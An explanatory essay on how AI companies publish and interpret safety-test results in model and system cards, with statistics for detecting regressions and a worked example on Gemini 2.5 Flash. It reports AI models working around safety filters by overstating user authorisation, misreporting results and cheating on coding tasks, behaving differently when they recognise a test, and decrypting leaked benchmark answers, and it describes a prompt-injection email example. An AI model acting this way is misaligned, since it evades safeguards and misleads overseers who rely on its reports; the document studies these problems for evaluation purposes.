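# How AI Companies Report Safety Test Results When They Release a Model

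## What a safety report is and what it contains

In 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model that broke the company's content rules more often than its predecessor, Gemini 2.0 Flash. Google published the test results showing this in a table near the end of its *Gemini 2.5 Flash Model Card* (2025), an eight-page document that anyone can download.

Most large AI developers publish a safety report when they release a model. The report describes what the model is for, how the company tested it and what the tests found. "Safety report" is a general name for any such document that includes safety tests; the companies call it a model card, a system card or a technical report. Its readers include regulators, outside researchers and businesses deciding whether to build on the model. They depend heavily on the developer, because the same company usually writes the test prompts, runs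 the model, picks the earlier model to compare it with and decides what to publish. Outsiders take part in some of the testing, but Anthropic noted in its *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 that it ran most of the evaluations in-house.

### Three names for overlapping documents

Margaret Mitchell and colleagues, then at Google, proposed the model card in a paper that circulated in 2018 and was formally published in 2019. They meant it to be a short document that accompanies a machine-learning model and tells people what the model is for, how well it performs and what its limits are. Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, made the model card a standard file. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, found that 498 of the site's 500 most-downloaded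 models had a card in January 2026, but only 376 of the 500 had fields specific to safety.

People usually use a model through a product, in which filters screen requests and standing instructions from the company steer the answers. A system card covers the model together with these safeguards. For example, Anthropic's September 2026 release included Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with the same weights (the numbers that training produces). Fable has extra safeguards that block some work in biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos is available only to vetted users. Anthropic states in each part of the card which of the two it tested, because a test of Mythos shows what the model can do, and a test of Fable shows what an ordinary customer will encounter.

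*Blueprints of Trust* (Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues, 2025) credits Meta with formalising the idea, under the name "system-level transparency", that describing the model alone leaves out some of the risk, because risk arises where data, model and product meet. Fakier's *System Cards Go Hard* tentatively dates the first actual system card to 2022, for OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2. OpenAI published one for GPT-4 in March 2023, and Anthropic followed. Anthropic called its document for Claude 3 a model card and changed the name to system card with Claude Sonnet 3.7, according to its *Model cards* list. The documents also grew longer. Willison's *System Card* noted at the time that the Claude 4 card ran to 120 pages, nearly three times the length of the one before it, and the September 2026 card runs past 200.

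A technical report resembles an academic paper and mainly describes how a company built a model and how well the model performs. It often covers a whole family of models. Google's *Gemini 2.5* (2025), for example, covers Gemini 2.5 Pro and 2.5 Flash as well as the older 2.0 Flash and Flash-Lite. Many technical reports have a safety section, but the format doesn't require one. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, compared several companies' documents in *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) and found one 22-page technical report with no content on safety evaluations.

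A safety report's title does not reliably indicate its contents. xAI calls its *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) a model card in the introduction. Simula, a Norwegian research institute, defines system cards as technical reports in its *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Section headings vary even more. *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) found 947 different section names in its sample of model documentation, including 97 for usage information alone. Someone comparing two companies' reports has to look for the tests in each one, because the titles and headings will not match.

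Companies began publishing these documents out of professional habit and later promised to continue. At a White House meeting in July 2023, several companies, including Google, voluntarily committed to publishing reports on significant new public models, covering safety tests and known limitations. At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, a larger group promised to publish safety frameworks, which are policies that specify which levels of capability require particular safeguards, and to be open about how they apply them. Neither promise was legally binding. In April 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that critics accused Google of breaking both promises by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro without a report.

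### Four kinds of test

Content-policy tests check whether a model will produce material that the company's rules forbid. Google's rules for Gemini cover child sexual abuse, hate speech, dangerous content such as the promotion of suicide, harassment, sexually explicit content, and medical advice that contradicts the scientific consensus. Companies usually give the model a fixed set of prompts, called an internal safety benchmark. An automated grader (another model or a classifier) then decides whether each answer breaks the policy. The violation rate is the share of answers that do.

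A model could reach a violation rate of zero by refusing everything, so a careful developer also counts over-refusals, which are refusals of requests that the policy allows. Anthropic (2026) measured both violations and over-refusals when it tested Claude Haiku 5.5, a small model released in October 2026, on elections. The test used 300 harmful requests, such as requests to spread false information about how to vote, and 300 legitimate ones, all modelled on real use. Haiku 5.5 responded safely to every harmful request and refused 0.33% of the legitimate ones. The older Claude Haiku 4.5 had refused none of the legitimate requests, but Anthropic says the difference is within the margin of error.

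Tests of resistance to manipulation check whether a model that behaves well when asked a harmful question outright will give way under pressure. In some tests, the pressure comes from the user. In a longer version of the election test, a second AI model, following instructions from Anthropic's policy staff, played a user who tried over several messages to talk Claude into breaking the rules. Through Anthropic's interface for developers, Haiku 5.5 responded appropriately throughout 99% of these conversations, compared with 93% for Haiku 4.5.

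Other attacks, called prompt injections, are placed in text that the model reads while doing a job. For example, an assistant that handles email may open a message containing hidden instructions to forward the user's private correspondence to a stranger. Prompt injection matters more as companies sell models that act on a computer as well as answer questions. On a benchmark built by the security company Gray Swan with the UK and US governments' AI testing bodies, the chance that an attacker would succeed within 15 attempts fell from 83.2% for Haiku 4.5 to 7.1% for Haiku 5.5. The number of attempts matters because an attacker who can try repeatedly is more likely to succeed than one who can try only once. The 7.1% is also an average across different uses. Attackers succeeded 0.2% of the time when Haiku 5.5 was writing code and 24.4% of the time when it was operating a computer through the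 screen, so the average understates the risk for a customer planning the second use.

Dangerous-capability tests measure whether a model could give serious help with, for example, a biological weapon or a cyberattack. Refusals can hide what the model can do, so for part of its biology testing of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic used an earlier version without the training that makes it decline harmful requests. On two long tasks about acquiring a virus, the model scored 0.81 and 0.87, above the 0.80 that Anthropic had set as the threshold for a notable result. On virology questions with images, it scored 0.58, while human experts averaged 0.22. It did much worse at designing DNA fragments that would get past the screening of companies that make DNA to order, meeting all the criteria for one pathogen out of ten. Anthropic doubts that this test is very informative about real viruses.

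The company uses these scores, along with exercises with human experts, to judge whether the model has reached the thresholds in its safety framework. Anthropic treated Mythos 5.1 as able to help someone with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon, but concluded that it could not replace the rare specialists a team would need to develop a new one. Companies sometimes skip part of this work for a smaller model. Google ran no separate assessment for Gemini 2.5 Flash, reasoning that the more capable Gemini 2.5 Pro had not reached any of Google's critical levels. That inference is reasonable for capabilities but would be a bad one for content policy, because a smaller model can easily behave worse than a larger one.

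Tests of the model's own conduct check whether it deceives or oversteps instructions when nobody has asked for anything harmful. For Claude Sonnet 5.5, released in September 2026, Anthropic ran about 4,100 simulated sessions and had another model review them for eight kinds of misleading behaviour, including flattery and false claims to have finished work. Sonnet 5.5 did better than Sonnet 5 on seven of the eight. Evidence can also come from real use. When Anthropic monitored Mythos 5.1 inside the company, it found rare cases of the model working around safety filters or faulty permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. These cases and other very rare lapses together made up less than 0.01% of the outputs it monitored.

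Conduct is probably the hardest of these areas to test, since a list of forbidden topics can't anticipate what a model will do on its own initiative. OpenAI acknowledged this difficulty in a change log six days after it published the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). It explained which of its alignment tests it had built only after training, and added that a lack of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

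Developers usually compare a new model's content-policy, manipulation and conduct results with those of a baseline, an earlier model that has taken the same test. A result worse than the baseline's is a regression, so whether a model has regressed can depend on the choice of baseline. For example, on Anthropic's automated audit of conduct, Mythos 5.1 did slightly worse than Claude Opus 5 but better than Claude Mythos 5. Reports often include an earlier model's score for dangerous-capability tests too, but developers judge those results against a threshold. A higher score on these tests mostly means that the new model is more capable, as the developer intended.

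### What each developer publishes in late 2026

Anthropic publishes a system card with each model. The September 2026 card covers seven areas: the catastrophic risks named in its safety framework, cybersecurity, harmful requests, the safety of agents (models that act on a computer), alignment, the model's own welfare, and capabilities. The next card came in November with the release described in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). The section numbers cited in Mowshowitz's review of that card, *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), match the September order through at least the first five sections, so it is fairly easy to follow one test from release to release. Anthropic also publishes a risk report, most recently in August 2026, that assesses all of its models together, and each system card then explains what the new model changes in that assessment. The company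 posts plain-language summaries on its Transparency Hub, which is the source of the Haiku and Sonnet figures above.

OpenAI collects its safety documents on its Deployment Safety Hub. Recent entries on OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page include system cards for GPT-6 Cyber and ChatGPT Images 2.6, and a model card for a classifier that detects images of child sexual abuse. GPT-6.1 Terra has only an addendum to the GPT-6 Astra card there, so anyone assessing Terra should read both. OpenAI also wrote a short safety overview for Astra, reporting that the model handles difficult harmful requests more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol while refusing fewer harmless ones. System cards gave results at launch, and an earlier OpenAI site, the Safety Evaluations Hub, was meant to keep publishing results afterwards, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI just published a new safety report on AI development*.

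Google spreads its results over more documents. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page lists a card for Gemini 4 Argon dated 13 October 2026 and one for Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash dated 5 November. The cards are short and only summarize the results of frontier-safety evaluations, which Google DeepMind publishes in full in separate safety reports. The cards also refer to one another. The *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, from February 2026, refers readers to the Gemini 3 Pro card for the model's known limitations and evaluation methods. For Gemini 3 Pro, the commentary *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims* counts three documents: a model card, a frontier-safety report and a supplement on methods.

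Meta also uses "system card" for documents that explain to ordinary users how Facebook and Instagram choose what to show. It has published 22 of these, and they don't help readers looking for a language model's safety results. In 2025, Meta issued a model card for Llama 4 that was about as long and detailed as Google's first card for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Fortune reported that safety experts criticised both. Meta's report on a later model, Muse Spark, follows a newer style, with explicit thresholds, scorecards and outside evaluations.

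xAI's card for Grok 4.20, from April 2026, has a plan of its own. The company measures behaviour under two headings, malicious use and loss of control, and then assesses dangerous capabilities in three areas: weapons of mass destruction, cybersecurity and the manipulation of people. Loss of control corresponds roughly to what Anthropic tests as alignment, but the two companies' figures are not interchangeable.

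The leading Chinese developers release many of their models as open weights, which anyone can download and run, and users often see the model card on Hugging Face first. Chae and colleagues searched the cards of the 500 most-downloaded models for safety-related terms. Cards for Alibaba's Qwen models, which made up about a fifth of the sample, mostly contained relatively few of these terms. Alibaba has a usage policy for Qwen, but the cards do not refer to it. DeepSeek's cards ranged from few terms to fairly many. Across the whole sample, the number of downloads explained less than 1% of the variation in how much the cards covered safety and governance. If anything, these counts overstate how much the cards report about safety testing, since a card can mention many hazards without reporting a single test.

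## Measuring whether a new model is less safe than the last

When a company calls a model safer than its predecessor, it means that the model scored better on tests that someone built, as Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) acknowledges. Most of the work in comparing the scores is making sure that the difference comes from the models, because the choice of prompts, the grader or chance can also produce one.

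### The procedure

The testers first choose the prompts. Some should come from people who want something harmful, and others should be innocent requests where a bad answer could still hurt someone, such as a question about the right dose of a drug. Difficult prompts produce more violations, which makes a difference easier to see, but the way testers find them can bias the comparison. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) describes a set built around cases that the company's existing models were not yet handling well. *Automating eval design and hillclimbing with Claude* (Martin, 2026) advises application developers against selecting cases because today's model fails them, since the test then captures that model's particular weaknesses. This can hide a regression. A new model that is no safer overall will fail on different prompts, many of which are not in the set, so it will tend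 to look better than the old one.

OpenAI also tested GPT-5.4 Thinking on ordinary traffic. It took anonymised user conversations with GPT-5.2 Thinking, had GPT-5.4 Thinking write a new final reply to each, and labelled the new replies automatically. It estimated that about one reply in 2,100 would violate its harassment policy (99.9534% would not). This kind of test is closer to what users encounter, but violations are so rare that testers would need roughly 50,000 conversations per model to have a four-in-five chance of detecting a doubling of the violation rate. OpenAI uses the results mainly to check for large deteriorations.

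Next, the testers run both models on the prompts under the same settings, including the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before the user's message), the randomness of its answers, the time it may spend reasoning and any filters around it. The testers should run the old model again because its published score may be out of date. OpenAI takes its comparison figures from the latest versions of its earlier models and warns that these figures may differ from those at launch.

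Outsiders can rarely check the settings used in a test. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim et al., 2026) analysed about 100,000 published results, mostly identified by model, benchmark and metric. It found that 96.5% of these combinations lacked at least one basic setting needed to reproduce the result. Where more than one organisation had reported the same metric, the scores differed by more than the paper's 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases. A gap of that size could easily hide a real regression or make one appear where there was none.

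An automated grader then marks each answer as a violation or not. Martin recommends using a different model from the one being tested and giving it a list of claims to check instead of a scale from 1 to 5. The testers then calculate each model's violation rate and subtract the old rate from the new. A rise from 5% to 9.1% is an increase of 4.1 percentage points, or 82% in relative terms.

Finally, people read the flagged answers, since some will turn out to be acceptable. Google relied partly on such false positives to explain Gemini 2.5 Flash's worse scores. OpenAI did a similar review for a test of whether a second model, the monitor, could detect misconduct by reading a model's reasoning. GPT-5.4 Thinking did worse than GPT-5 Thinking on two groups of tasks. In one group, the monitor had flagged generally suspicious behaviour, while the grader counted only one specific failure. OpenAI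 concluded that much of the drop probably came from this mismatch, and it plans to leave both groups out of future system cards until it has fixed them. Its reviewers also read cases the monitor had missed, which is good practice because a review limited to flagged answers can only lower the violation rate.

Human readers make mistakes too. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a test of whether models cheat on programming tasks. After skimming the runs that the grader had marked as cheating, peralice at first suspected bugs in the grader. A closer reading showed that the grader was right and that Claude Fable 5.2 had misreported the numbers in its own code. Reviewers are less likely to explain away a bad result if they don't know which model wrote each answer.

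### Whether the difference could be chance

Suppose a company tests its old model on 1,000 prompts and its new model on another 1,000 from the same source. The grader flags 50 answers from the old model and 91 from the new one, so the violation rate rises from 5% to 9.1%. Other prompts would have given slightly different rates. The standard error measures how much the difference would typically vary from one set of prompts to another:

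standard error = √[ p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂ ]

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two violation rates and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of prompts. The standard error is 1.14 points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the result, so the rise is 4.1 points plus or minus 2.2. If the company repeated the test many times, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true difference. This interval excludes zero, so chance is a poor explanation for the rise.

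With only 200 prompts per model and the same two rates, the margin grows to plus or minus 5.0 points. The interval now includes zero, so the company cannot rule out either no change or a rise of nine points. A small test that finds no significant difference is therefore weak evidence that the new model is as safe as the last. The company would need about 600 prompts per model to have a four-in-five chance of detecting the difference between these two rates.

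It can do better by giving both models the same prompts. Suppose that on 1,000 shared prompts, 60 answers turn from safe to unsafe and 19 turn from unsafe to safe. Another 31 prompts draw a violation from both models, so the rates are still 5% and 9.1%. The models agree on 921 of the prompts, and all the evidence of a change comes from the other 79. If b is the number of answers that got worse and c the number that got better, then:

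standard error = √[ b + c − (b − c)²/n ] / n

This gives about 0.9 points, and the company has had to write half as many prompts.

| Test | Rise in violations | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 200 separate prompts per model | 4.1 points | −0.9 to 9.1 |
| 1,000 separate prompts per model | 4.1 points | 1.9 to 6.3 |
| The same 1,000 prompts for both | 4.1 points | 2.4 to 5.8 |

These formulas assume that the prompts are independent. Test sets often violate this assumption because it is easy to turn one request into ten by rewording it. If every rewording gets the same result as the original, 1,000 prompts made from 100 requests provide only as much information as 100 prompts. With separate sets for each model, the margin would then be about seven points. Running each prompt several times reduces the effect of randomness in a model's answers, but it doesn't make up for having too few different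 requests.

Companies also run many tests at once. If two models were equally safe and a company compared them on 20 independent tests, there would be about a 40% chance that at least one test showed a statistically significant regression. Real results are also often mixed. Anthropic found that, in long conversations, Claude Opus 5.5 did better than Claude Opus 5 on biological weapons and worse on surveillance and influence operations. The best way to check whether a regression in one of many categories is real is to repeat that test with new prompts.

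### Mistakes by the grader

Adding prompts reduces the role of luck, but it does nothing about a grader that makes systematic mistakes. Two numbers describe these mistakes. Sensitivity is the share of real violations that the grader flags, and specificity is the share of acceptable answers that it correctly passes. The observed violation rate mixes real violations with false alarms:

observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

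Solving for the true rate gives the correction that epidemiologists use to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose the grader in the example has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 97% for both models. The old model's true rate is then (0.05 − 0.03)/0.87, or about 2.3%, and the new model's is about 7.0%. Both rates are lower than the observed ones, but the gap grows from 4.1 points to 4.7. Grader error that is the same for both models therefore cannot explain the rise.

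If the grader's specificity falls to 93% on the new model's answers and its sensitivity stays the same, the new model's true rate is only about 2.5%, and the rise nearly disappears. Specificity could easily drop this much if, for example, the company tuned its grader on the old model's short refusals and the new model writes long, acceptable answers that mention the forbidden subject. Style does change between models. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.4's answers on a set of health conversations averaged 3,311 characters, up from 2,676 for GPT-5.2.

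Reading the flagged answers can show which explanation is right. If specificity is 97% for both models, about 28 of the new model's 91 flagged answers will be false alarms. If it has dropped to 93% for the new model, about 68 will be. The company can tell these cases apart by reading 91 answers, which is much less work than measuring specificity directly. If it checked 200 acceptable answers from each model by hand, the margin of error on the difference between 97% and 93% would be about 4.3 points, too wide to confirm that the grader treats the two models differently.

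Missed violations are harder to find. If the grader's specificity is 97% for both models, the 909 new-model answers that it passed contain only about seven real violations, and reading 100 of them would turn up fewer than one on average. A company can estimate sensitivity better by collecting answers that people have judged to be violations and checking how many the grader flags. Those answers should include some from the new model, whose violations may be subtler than the old model's.

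### Why over-refusal has to be measured too

A rise in violations can mean that the new model has become more willing to answer everything, or that it has become worse at distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones. To tell which, the company also needs to test both models on legitimate requests about sensitive subjects. If the old model refused 8% of these and the new one refuses 3%, the new model has probably become less cautious in general, and the company has to decide whether fewer needless refusals justify the additional violations. If the new model still refuses 8% while its violations have nearly doubled, it has probably become worse at distinguishing the two kinds of request, and users get more harmful answers without any more help on legitimate requests.

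In Anthropic's tests of Opus 5.5 as an agent, the model seems less cautious than the others compared. It helped more often than any other model with legitimate security work and with tasks that could serve either attack or defence, and it refused malicious requests least often.

The company should report the rate of violations separately from the rate at which the model refuses harmless requests, because a combined score would hide how much harm the company is accepting in exchange for a more helpful model. Refusing to discuss the history of chemical weapons is a nuisance, but giving working instructions for making one could kill people. The company should also look at how serious the new violations are, as well as how many there are.

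### Why some tests must be held out

During training, developers repeatedly test a model and adjust it. After enough rounds, the model may do well on the test prompts without behaving better on others. OpenAI describes an extreme case in its GPT-5.4 card. The company drew its two prompt injection tests from the same data it used for training, so good scores could not show how the model would handle new attacks. GPT-5.4 still did slightly worse than its predecessor on one of them. A lower score on such a test deserves more attention than a higher one, because the training should have made the test easier.

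Held-out tests help detect when a model has learned its safety tests instead of becoming safer. At Google, people outside the model development team run held-out tests called assurance evaluations. They share only high-level findings with the developers and withhold the prompts, so the developers cannot train the model on those prompts. If a model improves on the development tests but not on the held-out ones, it has probably learned the development tests.

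Even a held-out test becomes less reliable if a company uses it too often. Suppose a company tests 20 versions of a model on 1,000 prompts each, and every version has a true violation rate of 5%. If chance affects each version's score independently, the lowest measured rate will be about 3.7% on average. If the company picks that version and publishes the same score, the model will look safer than it is. The company needs to test the chosen version again on new prompts and publish that result.

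Publishing the prompts creates another risk. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) reports that the answers to BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web, leaked online through papers, blog posts and discussions of code. In some cases, Claude Opus 4.6 identified the test and decrypted the answers. BrowseComp measures capability, but safety prompts could leak in the same way. Companies therefore have a good reason to keep the prompts private, but doing so prevents outsiders from inspecting them.

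### Changed tests, easy tests and missing safeguards

If a company changes the prompts or the grader between releases, it can no longer compare the new score with the old published one. Google refined its automated tests before it reported on Gemini 2.5 Flash, and it warned readers not to compare the results directly with earlier model cards. To make a fair comparison, a company can run the old model on the new test. It can also run both models on the old test to see whether changing the test altered their ranking.

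Tests that have become too easy hide regressions. Claude Haiku 5.5 had a perfect record on 300 harmful election requests, but a model that violates the policy on 0.5% of such requests would still get a perfect score about one time in five. A rise in the violation rate from 0.1% to 0.5% could therefore go unnoticed. OpenAI introduced harder content-policy prompts because models had come close to the maximum score on its earlier ones. It also replaced an older test of jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safety training) with one in which simulated attackers change their approach over several messages.

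The comparison also depends on which safeguards were active during each test. OpenAI's test on ordinary traffic covered the model alone, and the company expects fewer violations once its other protections are in place. Anthropic found that the safety instructions on claude.ai, its consumer website, improved Mythos 5.1's handling of harmful requests. Comparing a new model without safeguards to an old one with them could therefore show a regression that no user would experience, and the reverse could hide a real one.

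Ideally, a company tests both models in both conditions, which also shows how much it relies on its filters. A regression in the bare model matters even when the filters make up for it, because attackers look for ways past filters and business customers often write their own system prompts. *What Did We Actually Measure?* (Batalis, 2026) compares safety tests to laboratory experiments, whose results support claims only about the conditions tested. By that standard, a test of the bare model cannot establish how safe the finished product is, and a test on claude.ai provides little evidence about the safety of a customer's own application.

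### Evaluation awareness

Models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. If a model behaves better because it has noticed a test, its score will overstate how safe it is in use. A comparison between a new model and the last can be inaccurate even if both notice tests, because one may notice more often or change its behaviour more.

Anthropic's figures for Claude Mythos 5.2 suggest that evaluation awareness is becoming more common. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports from the model's system card that 43% of the transcripts from Anthropic's automated audit of conduct scored 6 or more for evaluation awareness, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1, 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. An investigator examined each transcript with tools that read the model's internal activity, and a judge rated the evidence from 1 to 10. A score of 1 meant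 that the tools found no sign of awareness. Scores from 2 to 5 meant that the evidence was weak or that the awareness had no connection to anything the model did. A score of 6 or more meant that the tools linked the awareness to a specific choice.

The 43% is therefore a narrower measure than the share of tests that Mythos 5.2 recognised as tests. It still doesn't show whether the model's choices became safer or more dangerous, or by how much. cheema criticises Anthropic for offering little or no estimate of this effect, and for confusing wording about how common awareness was. The first criticism matters more for comparing models, because without an estimate readers cannot correct the audit results the way they can correct for a grader's errors using its sensitivity and specificity. If Mythos 5.2 does better than Mythos 5.1 on the audit, some of the improvement may come from being better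 at spotting an audit. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, had already listed the possibility that awareness was more common than the company believed.

An outside experiment gives some idea of how large the effect could be. peralice gave Claude Fable 5.2, which is the same model as Mythos 5.2 with stronger safeguards, a task designed to tempt it into cheating, and it cheated in 34% of runs. When peralice added one sentence saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. The same sentence lowered Fable 5.1's rate only from 57% to 53%. The newer model cheated less both times, but the added sentence doubled the gap between the two models from 23 points to 46. peralice calls the work very tentative, and these figures come from just one task.

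Knowing that it is being tested does not always make a model look safer. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, OpenAI, 2026) studied how agents respond to warnings, restrictions or obstacles during long tasks. All six models did worse in the tests than in comparable real use. Telling a model that it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for had a large effect, and the results moved in opposite directions depending on whether the stated purpose was correct. The models that most often guessed the purpose wrongly also had the largest gaps between tests and real use.

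These findings may be compatible with peralice's. The added sentence revealed to Fable 5.2 both that it was in a benchmark and that the benchmark measured behaviour, and the second fact may have mattered more. A company could investigate this by running the same scenarios on both models in three versions: one with no hint, one that mentions a test and one that also gives its purpose. It would still need to compare the results with behaviour in real use. Hsu and Arnesen report that OpenAI has begun to track the gap between the two directly.

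## A worked example: Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash

Google compared two versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash, a preview dated 17 April 2025 and the final version, with Gemini 2.0 Flash. It reported both sets of results in the model card it updated on 26 June 2025. Each figure in the card's safety table is the change from Gemini 2.0 Flash's result on an automated test.

| Test | April preview | Final version | Better result |
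|---|---|---|---|
| Text safety | +4.1 | +8.7 | Lower |
| Image-to-text safety | +9.6 | +12.9 | Lower |
| Multilingual safety | −0.49 | +1.55 | Lower |
| Tone | +10.1 | +12.7 | Higher |
| Instruction following | +30.1 | +33.5 | Higher |

The three safety rows show changes in the violation rate. Text safety covers written prompts, image-to-text safety covers written answers to prompts that include a picture, and multilingual safety covers prompts in several languages. Tone measures how objectively the model words a refusal, and instruction following measures how well it does what users ask while remaining safe. A plus sign therefore means a regression in the safety rows and an improvement in the other two. For the final version, the +12.9 for image-to-text safety is the worst safety result in the table, while the +12.7 for tone is an improvement. Google marked regressions in red and improvements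 in green, but the colors are lost when the numbers are copied into plain text.

The final version did worse than the preview on all three safety tests. The rise in violations more than doubled for text and grew by a third for images, and the multilingual result went from a slight improvement to a slight regression. Google put the two versions' results side by side but did not comment on the decline.

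Some of the growth could come from changes to the tests, because Google warned that it had refined them since earlier cards. However, the preview's text and image figures in the June card match those in news coverage from early May. Either Google had not changed the tests in between, or it copied the old preview figures into the new table and ran only the final version on the refined tests, in which case the two columns are not strictly comparable. The first seems likelier, since Google presented the columns as a single comparison.

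Before the preview's results came out, critics were already faulting Google for its late report on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Dataconomy reported in April that the company had published nothing on 2.5 Flash beyond a promise that a report was "coming soon". In the same article, Thomas Woodside, a co-founder of the Secure AI Project, questioned whether Google was committed to timely safety evaluations. Once the results were out, the story spread quickly. *Google’s Gemini 2.5 Flash AI Shows Safety Regression Before Kids Rollout* (2025), an entry in the OECD's monitor of AI incidents, lists articles from 3 May. The May coverage could only concern the preview, whose text figure was less than half the size of the one for the model that Google put into general use.

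The entry also connects the results with Google's plan to open Gemini to children under 13. It classifies the matter as a hazard, meaning that harm was plausible but nobody had reported any. The connection is weaker than the headline suggests, because Google's table has no separate figure for child safety, and in other tests Google found that the new model performed about as well as Gemini 2.0 Flash in that area.

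### Percentage points without a starting rate

Google describes each score as "an absolute percentage increase or decrease in performance", so the figures are percentage points. Google DeepMind's later *Gemini 3.6 Flash* (2026) supports this reading, as it keeps the same sentence and labels the column "percentage point increase/decrease".

The June 2025 card does not give the old rate, and without it nobody can calculate how much worse the model became in relative terms:

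relative rise = change in percentage points / starting rate

The preview had three times as many violations as Gemini 2.0 Flash if the older model broke the policy on 2% of the text prompts, but only a tenth more if it broke the policy on 40%.

| Starting rate | Preview (+4.1 points) | Final version (+8.7 points) |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 6.1%, a relative rise of 205% | 10.7%, a relative rise of 435% |
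| 10% | 14.1%, a relative rise of 41% | 18.7%, a relative rise of 87% |
| 40% | 44.1%, a relative rise of 10% | 48.7%, a relative rise of 22% |

In the summary that opens the OECD entry, which is labelled as AI-generated, the model "generates 4.1% more unsafe text" than its predecessor. Most people would take this as a relative change, such as a rise from 1,000 unsafe answers to 1,041. Google reported a rise of 4.1 percentage points, or 41 more violations for every 1,000 prompts. The relative rise must have been larger than 4.1%, perhaps many times larger, because the two figures would match only if Gemini 2.0 Flash had broken the policy on every prompt, and then the rate could not have risen. The summary's wording therefore understates the increase Google reported rather than exaggerating it.

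The table does imply a minimum for the new model's violation rates. Since the old rate cannot have been below zero, a rise of 8.7 points means that the grader flagged at least 8.7% of the final version's text answers. For prompts with images, it flagged at least 12.9% of answers. These rates include the grader's false alarms. Google also doesn't describe how difficult its test prompts are, so the rates don't show how often an ordinary user would get a forbidden answer.

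Google also left out the number of prompts, so readers can't tell whether the small multilingual regression is real or due to chance. Suppose the starting rate was 10% and each model answered a separate set of prompts. A rise of 8.7 points would be hard to attribute to chance even with 200 prompts per model. Google would have needed about 3,100 prompts per model for a 95% confidence interval around the multilingual rise of 1.55 points to exclude zero.

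The settings used for the safety tests are also unclear. Gemini 2.5 Flash can reason before it answers, and developers can turn this thinking on or off. In the card's table of capability scores, Google labels the preview as thinking and Gemini 2.0 Flash as non-thinking, but the safety table has no such labels. A business that plans to turn thinking off to save money cannot tell whether the safety results apply to that use.

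### Google's explanation

Google says it trained Gemini 2.5 to follow instructions better and give fewer unhelpful responses, and that new models are more willing to engage with prompts that earlier ones may have wrongly refused. By this account, making the model more useful also led to some extra violations.

The table offers some support for this. Instruction following rose by 30.1 points in the preview and by another 3.4 in the final version, and text violations went up both times. But the instruction-following score combines doing what the user asks with staying safe, so it cannot show how many of the newly answered requests the policy allows. Refusal rates on permitted requests would show that, but the card doesn't report them. Google could also have compared the models prompt by prompt to see whether the new violations came from requests that the old model refused.

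Google then plays down the severity of the violations. Its staff reviewed flagged answers by hand and concluded that the losses were "overwhelmingly" either false positives or "not egregious". The non-egregious cases mostly involved explicit requests for sexually suggestive or hateful content in creative work, such as historical fiction. This makes the regression less alarming than one in, say, instructions for violence. A novelist writing about slavery may need a character to say hateful things, and an automated grader could easily mistake the dialogue for a violation.

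Google groups false positives, which don't break the policy, with "not egregious" answers, which do. The rise of 8.7 points amounts to 87 more flagged answers per 1,000 prompts. If 70 of the 87 were false positives, the real rise was only 1.7 points. If 17 were, it was 7 points. Google's sentence is consistent with either figure. If "overwhelmingly" means 95%, about four of the 87 were serious violations.

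To show that false positives caused the rise, Google would have needed to review flagged answers from both models and publish the share of flags its reviewers overturned for each. It doesn't report these shares, the number of answers the reviewers read, or whether they knew which model had written each answer. It also doesn't define "egregious". A severity scale, with the number of violations at each level for both models, would have let readers check the claim that the new violations were mild.

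The best evidence in Google's favour comes from its held-out assurance evaluations, where it reports "similar safety performance compared to Gemini 2.0 Flash" on content-safety policies, including child safety. It is odd that these results stayed similar while the development results got worse. Training too closely on the development tests cannot explain the difference, because that would have made the development results look better. Perhaps the development grader raised more false alarms, as Google suggests. But the held-out set may also have included fewer of the creative requests that caused problems in the development tests, or too few prompts to detect a change of this size.

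The held-out violation rates for both models, with the number of prompts, would help distinguish these possibilities. Google published only the word "similar", which it uses loosely. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026) describes the model's safety as similar overall to that of Gemini 3.7 Flash, although violations in the multilingual test rose by 5.4 points. It discloses that regression in the next sentence and calls it slight. If a change of that size counts as similar, the held-out tests of Gemini 2.5 Flash could have shown a regression larger than the preview's 4.1 points.

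Outsiders can't confirm my best reading of Google's evidence, so I would cautiously treat the regression as real, but probably smaller than 8.7 points and mostly mild.

Google described explicit requests for suggestive and hateful content, which implies that some of the violations were real. A model that answers more borderline requests will usually get more of them wrong.

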